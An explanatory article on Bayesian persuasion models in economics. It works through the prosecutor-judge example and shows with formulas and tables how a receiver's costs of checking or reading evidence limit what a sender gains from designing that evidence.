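# Persuasion when the receiver must pay to check or to attend

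## What is a persuasion model, and what does the receiver pay for?

In economics, a persuasion model describes a sender who wants a receiver to accept something, such as a claim, a product or a verdict. The receiver wants to accept it only if it is good. The sender can influence her only by choosing what evidence she will see, not by paying or threatening her, and she knows that he chooses it to suit himself. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) surveys applications of these models to bank stress tests, school grades, medical research and feedback to employees, among other things.

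The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In it, the receiver takes in the sender's evidence without effort and has no other source of information. Models in which she pays, either to investigate the facts herself or to process the sender's evidence, change one of those two assumptions and keep most of the rest.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The receiver cares about the state, which is either good or bad. She and the sender share a prior π, the probability that the state is good. The sender picks an experiment, which is a rule for which evidence appears in which state. He must choose the rule before anyone knows the state and cannot depart from it afterwards, which economists call commitment. The receiver learns the rule, sees the evidence it produces, and updates by Bayes' rule to a posterior μ. She then accepts or rejects.

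Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example has a prosecutor as sender and a judge as receiver. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, so the "good" state, the one in which accepting his case is right, is the one where the defendant is guilty. The prior is 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one, so her stake, the loss from a wrong action, is 1. She convicts once guilt is at least as likely as innocence, that is, from a posterior of 1/2 upward. (At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, and the model lets the tie go the sender's way.)

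The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result. If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he investigates until no doubt remains, she convicts only the guilty 30 percent. He can double the conviction rate with a less thorough investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant, but incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7 and otherwise clears him.

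Of a hundred defendants, thirty are guilty, and all thirty look guilty. Thirty of the seventy innocent defendants also look guilty, and the other forty do not. Half of the sixty who look guilty are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt for each of them is exactly 1/2, and she convicts. Her posterior for the other forty is 0, and she acquits. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

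The sender's gain is the probability of acceptance minus the probability of acceptance if the receiver knew the state, which here is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow use "gain" for the improvement over showing no evidence, which in this example is 0.6. The error probability, the chance that the receiver's final action is wrong, is also 0.3, since thirty innocent people are convicted in every hundred cases.

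Two features of this experiment hold well beyond the courtroom. The judge is certain she is right when she takes the action the prosecutor likes least, and she is indifferent between her actions when she takes the one he wants. Otherwise the prosecutor could do better. For example, if the incriminating files left her 60 percent sure of guilt, he could let a few more innocent defendants look guilty and she would still convict. An indifferent receiver also has the most to gain from checking for herself, which is how a checking cost limits the sender.

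### Reading the sender's best value off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow use the fact that a rational receiver's posteriors must average to her prior, however the sender designs his experiment. In the example, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If she expected the evidence to leave her more convinced on average, she should already be more convinced. They also prove the converse, that for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some experiment produces it. The sender therefore only has to choose how to spread the posteriors around the prior, instead of searching through every possible investigation for the best one, which would be hopeless.

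That problem can be solved graphically by plotting the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for every posterior below 1/2 and 1 from there on. An experiment with two possible posteriors corresponds to a straight line between two points on the graph, and its value to the sender is the line's height at the prior. The most the sender can get at each prior is given by the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. For the prosecutor, the envelope is 2μ for priors μ up to 1/2 and 1 afterwards, so at the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6.

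A demanding standard of proof protects the receiver even when the sender controls all the evidence. Suppose the judge minded a wrongful conviction nine times as much as a wrongful acquittal. She would convict only at a posterior of 0.9 or higher, so the envelope would climb more slowly. The prosecutor's best investigation would then win a conviction with probability 0.3/0.9, or one third, and his gain would shrink from 0.3 to about 0.03.

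The method is older than its use in persuasion. Kamenica traces it to work that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal the contents of the American arsenal. With two or three possible states, the analyst can read the answer off a graph. With more, the analyst can still use the envelope to learn something about the shape of the best experiment, but not to read off the solution.

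The commitment assumption gives the prosecutor more credibility than many real senders have, because it prevents him from hiding a bad test result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where the assumption is close to true. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), and the major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if its sponsors registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the outcomes stay the same if the sender may hide results, provided that the receiver knows which experiment he ran and can verify whatever he does send. If the sender cannot commit at all, the concave envelope still gives an upper bound on what he could achieve by any form of communication.

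They make a more delicate assumption in a footnote, that the prosecutor fully controls what information comes to light. An unexpected witness would upset his design, and so would a receiver who deliberately finds a witness of her own.

### What the judge gets out of it

If wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, the judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's evidence. Without any evidence, she acquits everyone and is right with probability 0.7. With the evidence, she correctly acquits forty defendants in a hundred and convicts the other sixty, of whom about half are guilty, so she is again right in seventy cases. She now convicts thirty innocent people instead of acquitting thirty guilty ones.

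Information is valuable to a decision maker only if it sometimes makes her strictly prefer an action other than the one she would have taken without it. The sender has designed his evidence so that it never does this. If the file is exculpatory, the receiver acquits, as she would have done anyway. If it is incriminating, it leaves her exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so she gains nothing by convicting.

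This arrangement breaks down if reading the file takes the judge any effort, because she then has no reason to open it.

### Checking and reading

A receiver can face two kinds of cost. A checking cost is what she spends to learn about the state independently of the sender, and a reading cost is what she spends to take in the evidence that the sender supplies. For example, someone buying a used car from a private seller incurs a checking cost if she pays a mechanic to inspect it, and a reading cost if she spends an evening going through the seller's service records.

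The distinction matters because an independent check can reveal information that the sender's evidence doesn't contain, while closer reading of that evidence cannot. The mechanic may find rust that appears nowhere in the folder, but however patiently the buyer reads, she can learn from the folder only what the seller put there. Statisticians make this precise with an ordering due to David Blackwell, in which one experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to the first yields the second. A hurried reader extracts a noisy version of the sender's evidence, which can never be more informative than the evidence itself.

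The two costs also affect the sender differently. When the cost of checking is low, he has to worry about what the receiver will find out for herself, whereas a high cost of reading means she may not look at what he shows her.

### Rational inattention and the price of information

Most models of either activity borrow their account of effort from the theory of rational inattention, which assumes that people choose what to learn by weighing its value against the effort of learning it. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, introduced the idea in macroeconomics. The people in his model respond to the world through a channel of limited capacity, which caps how much information they can use. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, replace the fixed cap with effort that increases with the amount learned, and apply the idea to choices among a handful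 of options. In one of their examples, a firm interviewing job candidates must decide how long to talk to each of them and what to ask before it decides whom to hire.

Within a single decision, a binding limit on capacity acts like a price per unit, but the two lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If more is at stake, a person who pays by the unit will study harder, while someone already at the limit of a fixed capacity cannot. The same difference separates a receiver who pays for each check from one who has a checking budget, meaning a fixed number of checks.

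The simplest way to price information is to charge the receiver a flat fee c for a check that reveals the state. A receiver who doesn't pay learns nothing. A judge who knows only the prior would pay up to 0.3 for this check, because it would remove a 0.3 probability of error.

A flat fee leaves no room for a quick glance or a half-careful reading. For these, economists usually turn to the Shannon cost, after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two states the entropy of a belief μ is

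H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ),

which is zero when the receiver is certain and highest, at 0.693, when she thinks both states equally likely. The Shannon cost is λ times the expected fall in entropy, where λ is the price of a unit of information.

In the prosecutor example, the entropy of the judge's belief at the prior is H(0.3) = 0.611. An exculpatory file reduces it to 0. An incriminating file raises it to H(0.5) = 0.693, because the judge moves from a fairly confident view to even odds. The expected entropy after seeing the file is therefore 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.416, a fall of 0.611 − 0.416 = 0.195. Taking in all of this evidence would cost a judge with Shannon costs 0.195λ, while learning the state for certain would cost her 0.611λ.

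Matějka and McKay show that if someone learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, the Shannon cost is proportional to the expected number of questions. On this reading, the prosecutor's evidence amounts to about 0.28 of a question, averaged over many cases. They also show that multiplying all the payoffs by some number has the same effect on behaviour as dividing λ, the price of information, by that number, so only the ratio of payoffs to λ matters.

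A judge with no prosecutor would have to learn everything herself, at the same information cost. Matějka and McKay's central result is that a rationally inattentive person's choices are random but follow a formula. In each state, the probability that she picks an action is proportional to how often she picks it overall, multiplied by e raised to the power of its payoff divided by λ. This makes her more likely to pick actions with higher payoffs in that state, and the effect is stronger when λ is smaller. In the judge's problem with λ = 0.5, the formula implies that she studies each case until her posterior probability of guilt reaches either 0.88, when she convicts, or 0.12, when she acquits. She convicts in 24 percent of cases and errs in 12 percent. If λ is above about 1.18, she learns nothing and acquits everyone.

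Under Shannon's formula, the cost of learning the truth depends on what one believed beforehand. Certainty costs 0.693λ for someone who starts with a belief of 1/2, but only 0.199λ for someone who starts at 0.05. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) study a sender who pays to produce evidence. They object that this dependence makes little sense for something like a drug trial, which uses the same resources whatever anyone believed at the start. By the same reasoning, the Shannon cost suits mental effort better than it suits a mechanic's bill, which is closer to a flat fee.

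Entropy is only one possible measure of uncertainty. Gentzkow and Kamenica allow any concave function of beliefs, because concavity is exactly the condition under which information reduces uncertainty on average. They mention residual variance as one alternative, which for two states is 2μ(1 − μ). By that measure, the prosecutor's evidence reduces uncertainty from 0.42 to 0.30, or by 29 percent, compared with 32 percent under entropy.

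Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, sort such costs into classes. The class that matters most for persuasion is called uniformly posterior-separable. A cost belongs to it if it equals the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on the prior. The Shannon cost is one example. With any such cost, learning in two stages costs on average as much as learning the same thing all at once, because the falls in uncertainty add up. Caplin and colleagues point out that the class captures many forms of sequential learning. It is also easy to work with, because one can include the cost in the payoff at each posterior and still use the concave envelope.

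There are also empirical reasons to use the wider class. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in a draft of the same paper, list ways in which people in experiments depart from the Shannon model. For example, the model implies that all pairs of states are equally easy to tell apart, but people find similar things harder to distinguish than dissimilar ones. Theorists often keep the Shannon cost anyway because it gives exact formulas. A result that holds for the whole class deserves more trust than one that depends on entropy.

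### Four yardsticks

There are at least four ways to judge whether a lower cost of checking or reading has improved things: the sender's gain, the error probability, the informativeness of the sender's evidence, and the receiver's welfare after subtracting her costs. The sender's gain is the probability of a wrongful acceptance minus the probability of a wrongful rejection, while the error probability is the sum of the two. The gain and the error probability are therefore equal only if the receiver never rejects anything good. This is true of the prosecutor's best experiment, where both are 0.3, but of few other experiments.

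Gentzkow and Kamenica's version of the example, in which the prosecutor pays for his investigation, shows how much the measures can differ. At one level of cost, proof of innocence is too expensive for him to produce, and his best investigation leaves the judge with a probability of guilt of 0.15 or 1/2, instead of 0 or 1/2. She convicts in 43 percent of cases. The table compares this case with the others worked out above, all with prior 0.3 and stake 1. Its fifth column measures the sender's evidence by the entropy it removes, and the last gives the probability that the judge is right minus what she spends on learning.

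| Situation | Probability of conviction | Sender's gain | Error probability | Entropy removed by the sender's evidence | Judge's welfare net of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Prosecutor's best investigation, free to him | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.70 |
| Prosecutor's best investigation, costly to him | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.072 | 0.70 |
| Judge learns alone, λ = 0.5 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.76 |
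| Full evidence, free to read | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 1.00 |

Across the first three rows, the sender's gain runs from −0.30 to 0.30 and the evidence goes from empty to moderately informative, but the judge's error probability and payoff stay the same. The error probability alone therefore doesn't show the effect of the prosecutor's choices, even though he gets thirty innocent people convicted in every hundred cases.

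Blackwell's ordering of experiments by informativeness leaves many pairs unranked, because neither experiment is a noisy version of the other. Entropy ranks every pair, but it can favor an experiment that is less useful to a particular receiver because it tells her a lot about something that hardly affects her decision. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with four states in which this difference matters. When evidence is free to produce, the sender reveals everything about an aspect of the state that matters little to the receiver, and nothing about the other aspect. When evidence has a small cost, he reveals something about the aspect she cares about, and she is better off than when it was free.

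Once the receiver's effort is subtracted, her welfare can improve much less than her accuracy. The judge who learns alone is right 88 percent of the time, against 70 percent when she acquits everyone, but her effort offsets the equivalent of 12 points of that 18-point gain.

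## How does the cost of a check limit the sender's gain?

Suppose the judge can hire her own investigator. After seeing the prosecutor's file and before giving her verdict, she may pay a fee c to learn for certain whether the defendant is guilty. Both sides know the fee. Everything else is unchanged, with a prior of 0.3, a stake of 1 and an investigation that costs the prosecutor nothing.

### A perfect check at a known fee

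Suppose the judge's posterior probability of guilt is μ and the fee for a check is c. Convicting without checking gives her μ, the probability that she is right, and acquitting without checking gives her 1 − μ. Checking gives her 1 − c, since she is then sure to be right but has paid the fee. If the fee is below 1/2, she convicts without checking only when μ is at least 1 − c, acquits without checking only when μ is at most c, and checks in between. With a fee of 0.2, for instance, she checks when μ is between 0.2 and 0.8.

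The prosecutor can gain only from convictions that the judge doesn't check. If a file leaves her 60 percent sure of guilt and she hires the investigator, she convicts with probability 0.6, just as she would if she had known the truth all along, so the prosecutor gains nothing.

He therefore needs files that leave her at 1 − c or above, and as before he does best to leave her exactly at the threshold. His best experiment leads to a posterior of either 0 or 1 − c. Because the posteriors must average to the prior, the incriminating file appears with probability π/(1 − c), and she convicts every time it does. Subtracting π, the rate at which a fully informed judge would convict, leaves

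sender's gain = π/(1 − c) − π = πc/(1 − c).

With a fee of 0.2, all thirty guilty defendants in a hundred look guilty, and so do 7.5 innocent ones on average. The judge convicts all 37.5 without a check, and the prosecutor's gain is 0.075, a quarter of what it was when she could not check. At a fee of 0.1 it falls to 0.033. At a fee of 0.5 it is 0.3 again, and beyond that the check constrains nothing, because even a judge at even odds would rather guess than pay. (The formula holds for priors up to 1 − c. Above that, she convicts without any evidence, and the prosecutor has no reason to produce any.)

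One can derive the same number without working out the best experiment. The judge never convicts unchecked when the chance of innocence exceeds c, so her unchecked convictions include at most c/(1 − c) innocent people for each guilty one. Since the guilty make up a share π of all defendants, the innocent people she convicts make up at most a share πc/(1 − c) of all defendants. This argument doesn't depend on the prosecutor's commitment or on how he produces his evidence, so the formula is an upper limit on what any sender could gain from a receiver who draws the right conclusions from what she sees.

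A check can protect the judge even when it costs more than the 0.3 she would pay for it without a prosecutor. For example, a check at a fee of 0.4 reduces the prosecutor's gain from 0.3 to 0.2. His original evidence led her to see a 50% chance that the defendant was guilty. At that point a check is worth 0.5 to her, which is more than the fee, so he has to make his evidence more reliable to keep her from buying one.

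### The fee matters only relative to the loss

Whether a fee of 0.2 is small or large depends on what the judge stands to lose. Let L be her loss from a wrongful conviction. If she convicts without checking at a posterior of μ, her expected loss is (1 − μ)L, and she accepts that risk only if it is no greater than the fee c. The threshold becomes 1 − c/L and the sender's gain becomes πc/(L − c). Doubling both c and L leaves the threshold and the gain unchanged.

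Her loss from a wrongful acquittal, M, does not appear in the gain. It affects only the fee above which the check no longer limits the gain, which is LM/(L + M), or 1/2 when both losses are 1. Above that fee, her ordinary standard of proof is the stricter constraint.

The judge who minds a wrongful conviction nine times as much as a wrongful acquittal limits the prosecutor's gain to about 0.033 by her standard of proof alone. If she can also check for a fee of 0.2, about 2 percent of her loss from a wrongful conviction, he has to leave her 98 percent sure of guilt, and his gain falls to 0.007. His gain was 0.075 with the same fee when the judge minded both errors equally.

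A mechanic who charges $150 for an inspection protects a buyer better when a bad purchase would cost her more. If a bad car would cost her $3,000, and missing a good one would cost her about as much, the seller's evidence has to leave her 95 percent sure the car is good before she'll skip the inspection. If a bad motorbike would cost her only $500, the evidence has to leave her just 70 percent sure. With a prior of 0.3, the seller's gain would be 0.016 on the car and 0.13 on the motorbike.

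### A receiver who can learn as much as she likes

Matysková and Montes (2023), in *Bayesian persuasion with costly information acquisition*, give the receiver more freedom than a flat fee does. After seeing the sender's evidence, she can design any further experiment and pay for it at a uniformly posterior-separable cost, such as the Shannon cost. The model allows any finite number of states and actions, and the players may agree or disagree about which action is best in each state.

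Matysková and Montes's main result is that the sender has an optimal policy under which the receiver never investigates further. At every posterior belief the policy gives her, she prefers to act at once rather than pay to learn more. In the 2021 working-paper version of the article, they add that if the game has only one equilibrium, it has this property.

The proof starts with the receiver. Suppose the sender's evidence leaves her unsure and she investigates, ending at one of several posteriors. She won't want to investigate again at any of them. If she did, she could have included the second round in the first for the same average cost, so her first plan would not have been her best. Her behavior at a given posterior also doesn't depend on how she reached it.

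The sender can produce evidence at no cost, and it can lead to any posteriors that average to the prior. He can therefore replace evidence that would have led the receiver to investigate with more detailed evidence that brings her directly to the posteriors she would have reached herself. She then has no reason to investigate, so she takes the same actions with the same probabilities, and he does exactly as well as before. She saves the cost of investigating. Matysková (2018), an earlier paper with the same title, compares this argument to the revelation principle, the result in mechanism design that anyone designing, say, an auction can restrict attention to rules under which people report truthfully.

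Suppose the judge has Shannon costs with λ = 0.5 and the prosecutor keeps the experiment that worked well for him when she could not investigate. It leaves her at even odds in sixty cases out of a hundred. She now studies each of those cases until her probability of guilt reaches 0.88 or 0.12. Both outcomes are equally likely, so she convicts in thirty cases and acquits in the other thirty, and the prosecutor's gain is zero.

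The prosecutor could bring about the same verdicts by sorting the sixty files himself into thirty strong ones and thirty weak ones. But if he does the sorting, he can win more convictions. About 3.6 of the thirty defendants with weak files are guilty, and he never convicts them. If he builds strong files against them too, he can also build strong files against a few more innocent defendants before the judge's posterior drops back to 0.88. He ends up with strong files against all thirty guilty defendants and about four innocent ones, so the judge convicts 34 percent of defendants without investigating anyone.

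The argument relies on two properties of her learning. First, her measure of uncertainty and her price λ do not depend on what she already believes. Matysková and Montes describe someone who learns more easily once she is fairly sure, perhaps because she then knows whom to ask. More detailed evidence could prompt her to investigate further when the sender would rather she didn't. Second, she can choose her experiment as freely as he can. If she can buy only a test of fixed, imperfect accuracy, he may do best to let her run it, and models in which the receiver does check often have a restriction of this kind. The perfect check at a flat fee is just as restrictive, but he still prefers to avoid it because he gains nothing from a verdict that always matches the truth.

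A further technical condition is that the sender must have a best policy. Montes (2025), in *Existence of equilibria in persuasion games with costly information acquisition*, proves that one exists when the receivers' cost of learning belongs to a stricter version of the same class, and constructs an example outside it in which the sender has none.

### Working out the sender's best evidence

Without the no-learning result, finding the sender's best experiment would require solving the receiver's learning problem at every belief she might hold and then drawing the concave envelope over the results. This is manageable with two states but soon becomes intractable with three or more, because the receiver would learn at infinitely many beliefs and no simple formula describes what she would do at each.

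Matysková and Montes avoid the problem by considering only the beliefs at which the receiver would not learn. These beliefs form regions, one for each action she might take without learning. Her action is the same throughout a region, so the sender loses nothing by splitting an interior belief among the region's corners in proportions that keep the average unchanged. He can therefore use only the corners, and he never needs more posteriors than there are states. With Shannon costs, the regions have flat sides and finitely many corners, so one can list the candidate experiments and compare them.

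For the judge with λ = 0.5, the region for acquittal runs from 0 to 0.12 and the region for conviction from 0.88 to 1. The four corners give four pairs that straddle the prior of 0.3:

| Posteriors the prosecutor produces | Probability of conviction |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.12 and 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 0.12 and 1 | 0.21 |

The first pair is the prosecutor's best. The third repeats what the judge would do without a prosecutor. The method also covers the standard model, which is the limit as λ grows without bound. In that limit, the region for conviction starts at 1/2, and the first pair becomes the prosecutor's original experiment.

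### The bound with Shannon costs

In Matysková's own example, a seller tries to get a buyer to purchase a music CD. The buyer gains 1 if she buys it and it suits her, loses 1 if she buys it and it doesn't, and gets 0 if she doesn't buy it. Her payoff difference between accepting and rejecting is the same as the judge's, so the thresholds are the same too.

The thresholds come from comparing the benefit of slightly more accuracy with its cost. Suppose a judge at even odds plans to study a case until she assigns probability μ to the verdict she favors. Raising μ slightly raises her chance of being right by the same amount. Each unit of that increase is worth 1 to her and, under the Shannon cost, costs her λ ln(μ/(1 − μ)). She stops where the two are equal, when the odds in favor of her verdict reach e^(1/λ) to one. This is a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)), and she convicts without checking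 if her initial belief in guilt is at least this high.

Whenever the prosecutor's best posteriors are 0 and some threshold, his gain equals the prior divided by the odds at that threshold. For the flat fee those odds are (1 − c)/c, which gives πc/(1 − c) again. For the Shannon cost they are e^(1/λ), which gives

sender's gain = πe^(−1/λ).

The next table puts the two kinds of cost side by side, again with a prior of 0.3 and a stake of 1.

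| Judge's cost of learning | Posterior from which she convicts unchecked | Probability of conviction | Sender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, c = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| Flat fee, c = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.075 |
| Flat fee, c = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| Flat fee, c = 0.5 or more | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| Shannon, λ = 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Shannon, λ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.041 |
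| Shannon, λ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.110 |
| Shannon, λ = 2 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.182 |

When the cost of learning is already low, lowering it further shrinks the sender's gain by a much larger factor under the Shannon cost than under a flat fee. Halving a small flat fee roughly halves the gain, whereas halving λ from 0.5 to 0.25 divides it by more than seven.

A Shannon cost gives the judge some protection at any λ, however high, whereas a flat fee of 0.5 or more gives her none. This is because a judge who is exactly undecided benefits from even slightly informative evidence, and acquiring so little information costs almost nothing. At λ = 2, the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone if there were no prosecutor, but her ability to learn still reduces the prosecutor's gain by more than a third.

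These figures assume that entropy is the right measure of uncertainty. If residual variance is used instead, the same comparison of accuracy and cost gives a threshold of 1/2 + 1/(4λ), as long as λ is at least 0.5. At λ = 1 the sender's gain would be 0.10, close to the 0.11 under entropy. At λ = 0.5 the threshold reaches 1 and he gains nothing, whereas under entropy he would still gain 0.04.

### What happens when learning gets cheaper

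Matysková and Montes prove that the sender never gains when the receiver's learning cost λ falls. A lower λ can only shrink the regions in which she acts without learning. Any experiment that deters her from learning at the lower cost would therefore also deter her at the higher one, so the sender has a smaller set of experiments to choose from. This result holds for any number of states and actions.

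They also show that, with two states and two actions, the receiver never loses if the sender benefits from persuasion at every λ and certain ties do not arise. Only a few kinds of experiment can be optimal for the sender. If the players want the same action in each state, he reveals everything, whatever λ is. If he wants acceptance regardless of the state, as the prosecutor does, he reveals just enough for her to accept without looking further, and he must reveal more when λ is lower. If they disagree in both states, he reveals nothing and does not benefit from persuasion, so the assumption rules this case out. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, cite the two results as Propositions 3 and 4 of the journal article. The second is Proposition 5 in the working paper.

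The restriction to two actions matters, because with three or more a receiver can end up worse off when learning gets cheaper.

The improvement is large for the judge. Her payoff against the prosecutor is 1 − πe^(−1/λ), or 0.96 at λ = 0.5, compared with 0.70 if she could not learn for herself and 0.76 if she had no prosecutor. She does best with both a prosecutor and the ability to check his work, because he can investigate for free and her checking ability makes him investigate properly. When she can check, the entropy that his evidence removes rises from 0.195 to 0.49, out of a possible 0.611. All four measures improve from the judge's point of view in this example.

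### Why an unused check still disciplines the sender

The judge never investigates in any of these examples, but the option matters because she would use it if the evidence were a little worse. Suppose the fee is a flat 0.2 and the prosecutor lets 12.9 innocent defendants in a hundred look guilty instead of 7.5. The judge is then 70 percent sure of guilt in each of the 42.9 incriminating files. Convicting on such a file has an expected loss of 0.3, so she pays 0.2 to have it checked. The investigator clears the innocent defendants, she convicts only the thirty guilty ones, and the prosecutor's gain drops from 0.075 to zero.

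Once she has seen a file of that quality, checking is the better choice for her, so she doesn't have to promise to check or build a reputation for it. The prosecutor knows her fee and her stake, so he can work this out before he designs his investigation.

It is therefore a mistake to judge a checking option by how often people use it. If the prosecutor responds in this way, a judge who can check for a fee of 0.1 never does so, but convicts only about three innocent people in a hundred cases. A judge who cannot check at all convicts thirty. A court that dismissed its unused investigator to save money would convict about 27 more innocent people in every hundred cases.

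### What the bound depends on

The sender gains exactly πc/(1 − c) only if he knows the receiver's cost, so that he can place his evidence just at her threshold. Lukyanov and Safaryan study receivers who can buy a perfect check for a fee that only they know. Suppose that the judge's fee is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. When evidence is free to produce, their formula puts the prosecutor's best incriminating file at a posterior of 0.71, and the judge has about 59 percent of those files checked. He gains about 0.05, compared with an average of 0.12 if he could see her fee each time and adjust his evidence to it. The ceiling still applies to each judge at her own fee, but he stays well below it because he doesn't know the fee, and checks now take place.

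The prosecutor also needs evidence to be free. If he has to pay for it, supplying everything the receiver would have learned by checking is no longer harmless to him. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, the sender's cost rises with the variance of the posteriors he produces. Cheaper checking hurts him if that cost is low, as in the calculations above, but may help him if it is high. In the high-cost case, some receivers who have seen unfavorable evidence check, discover that the state is good, and accept, so he gets acceptances without paying for the evidence behind them. Even when his investigation is costly, his gain can't exceed πc/(1 − c), because that ceiling depends only on when the receiver is willing to accept without checking.

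The sender's gain can exceed that ceiling if the receiver is mistaken about the sender's investigation. The judge with a fee of 0.2 convicts without a check because she believes the prosecutor's investigation incriminates only about 11 percent of innocent defendants. Suppose it actually incriminates 43 percent of them, as his original one did. She would then see sixty incriminating files in a hundred. She would take each to be 80 percent reliable, when it is only 50 percent reliable, and convict all sixty defendants without a check. The prosecutor's gain would be 0.3, the same as if she had no investigator to call on.

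## Which claims get checked, and does it matter who commits first?

In the simplest model, a prosecutor knows how much a judge must pay for a perfect check, and he makes his evidence just informative enough that she never pays for one. Matysková and Montes found the same for a judge who can learn as flexibly as she likes. In practice, though, insurers send adjusters to look at damaged buildings, companies audit the firms they plan to buy, and newspapers employ people to check politicians' claims.

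The receiver does check when the sender knows or controls a little less. If he can't observe her cost of checking, as in Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, receivers with the lowest costs will still go to an investigator even when his evidence satisfies most others. If checks sometimes fail, he may prefer to let her check and hope the check fails. And if he can't commit to an investigation in advance, she has little reason to believe him without checking.

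### A check that sometimes fails

Suppose the judge's investigator charges 0.05 but finds out the truth only half the time. When he fails, she knows only what she learned from the prosecutor's file. If she thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, she would be wrong half the time without him, and he would prevent half of those errors. His help is worth 0.25 to her, which is more than his fee, so she hires him. To keep her from checking, the prosecutor would have to leave her 90 percent sure of guilt, and she would then convict about 33 defendants in a hundred.

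The prosecutor does better with his original evidence, which makes 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants look guilty. The judge has all 60 files checked. The investigator clears about 15 of the innocent defendants, and the judge convicts the other 45. The prosecutor's gain is 0.15, compared with 0.033 if he had deterred the check.

Yang (2024), in *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, studies such checks when quality can take any value between 0 and 1. (The *Journal of Economic Theory* published the paper in 2026 under a slightly different title.) The receiver gets the quality minus a price if she accepts, and nothing if she rejects. She can pay for a check that either reveals the exact quality or, with some fixed probability, reveals nothing. The sender wants her to accept and commits to a rule that assigns a message to each quality.

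In Yang's example, an online platform earns a commission on every sale. Product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the price is 0.6. If customers can't check, the platform recommends everything above 0.2. The recommended products are then worth 0.6 on average, so customers are just willing to buy them. The platform sells 80 percent of its products, although only 40 percent are worth the price.

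Now let customers pay 0.01 for a check that succeeds nine times out of ten. The platform's best policy has three messages:

| Quality | Platform's message | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | No recommendation | Neither checks nor buys |
| 0.34 to 0.50, or above 0.92 | Recommendation only | Checks, and buys unless she finds a quality below 0.6 |
| 0.50 to 0.92 | Recommendation to buy immediately | Buys without checking |

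Sales fall from 80 to 51.6 percent of products, and the error probability falls from 0.40 to 0.116. The customer's average payoff rises from zero to about 0.07 once she has paid for her checks. (Yang gives 0.0755, which seems to leave out the fees and the bad purchases that follow failed checks.)

Yang proves that the sender never needs more than these three messages, whatever the distribution of qualities. A receiver can check or not, and she can plan to accept or to reject if she learns nothing further, which makes four possible recommendations. The sender never uses "check, and reject unless you find good news". He would do better to reveal the quality of those products outright, because the good ones would then sell every time instead of only when the check succeeds. For the same reason, he recommends every product that is worth its price.

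### Why the middle goes unchecked

Borderline products do not attract the most checks, even though the decision to buy them is the closest, because a mistake about one costs the customer little. If she buys a product of quality 0.55 for 0.6, she loses only 0.05, so the platform can include many such products in the group it tells her to buy immediately without making a check worth the fee. Buying a product of quality 0.35 at the same price would cost her 0.25, five times as much. The platform puts that product in the group she checks, where it still sells one time in ten.

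The best products are in that group for a different reason. A customer whose check fails must still be willing to buy, so the products she checks must be worth at least the price of 0.6 on average. A product of quality 0.95 is worth 0.35 more than the price, which makes up for two products of quality 0.425. That surplus would be wasted in the group she doesn't check. There, a good product helps the platform by making a bad purchase less likely, and one of quality 0.65 does this as well as one of 0.95.

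The customer therefore checks the best and the worst of the products the platform recommends. Better products still sell at least as often as worse ones, so a seller who supplies information to the platform has no reason to make his product look worse than it is. Yang points out that some optimal designs for bank stress tests lack this property, because they give certain weaker banks higher scores than stronger ones.

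The checks disappear if the receiver can repeat them until one succeeds. The judge whose investigator charges 0.05 per attempt and succeeds half the time would then need two attempts on average, so she could learn the truth for about 0.10. The prosecutor would no longer benefit from failed checks, so he would leave her 90 percent sure of guilt, and she would convict without checking. Yang shows that unlimited attempts have the same effect in the model with many qualities. Checks therefore return when the receiver cannot fix a failure by trying again, for example because a document is lost or a deadline has passed.

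### More disclosure than under a fixed checking rate

Suppose instead that nine in ten customers learn the true quality whatever the platform does, perhaps because they read reviews elsewhere. The platform's message then matters only to the tenth customer, so the platform designs it as if nobody were informed and goes back to recommending everything above 0.2.

When customers decide for themselves whether to check, a weaker recommendation leads more of them to check, which gives the platform a reason to disclose more. Yang proves that the platform always discloses at least as much as it does under a fixed rate. Under a fixed rate, it uses the lowest cutoff at which the recommended products are still worth the price on average. When customers choose, the products they check and the products they don't must each be worth the price on average, so all the products above the cutoff together must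 be too. The cutoff therefore can't be lower than under a fixed rate, and splitting the recommended products into two groups gives customers more information.

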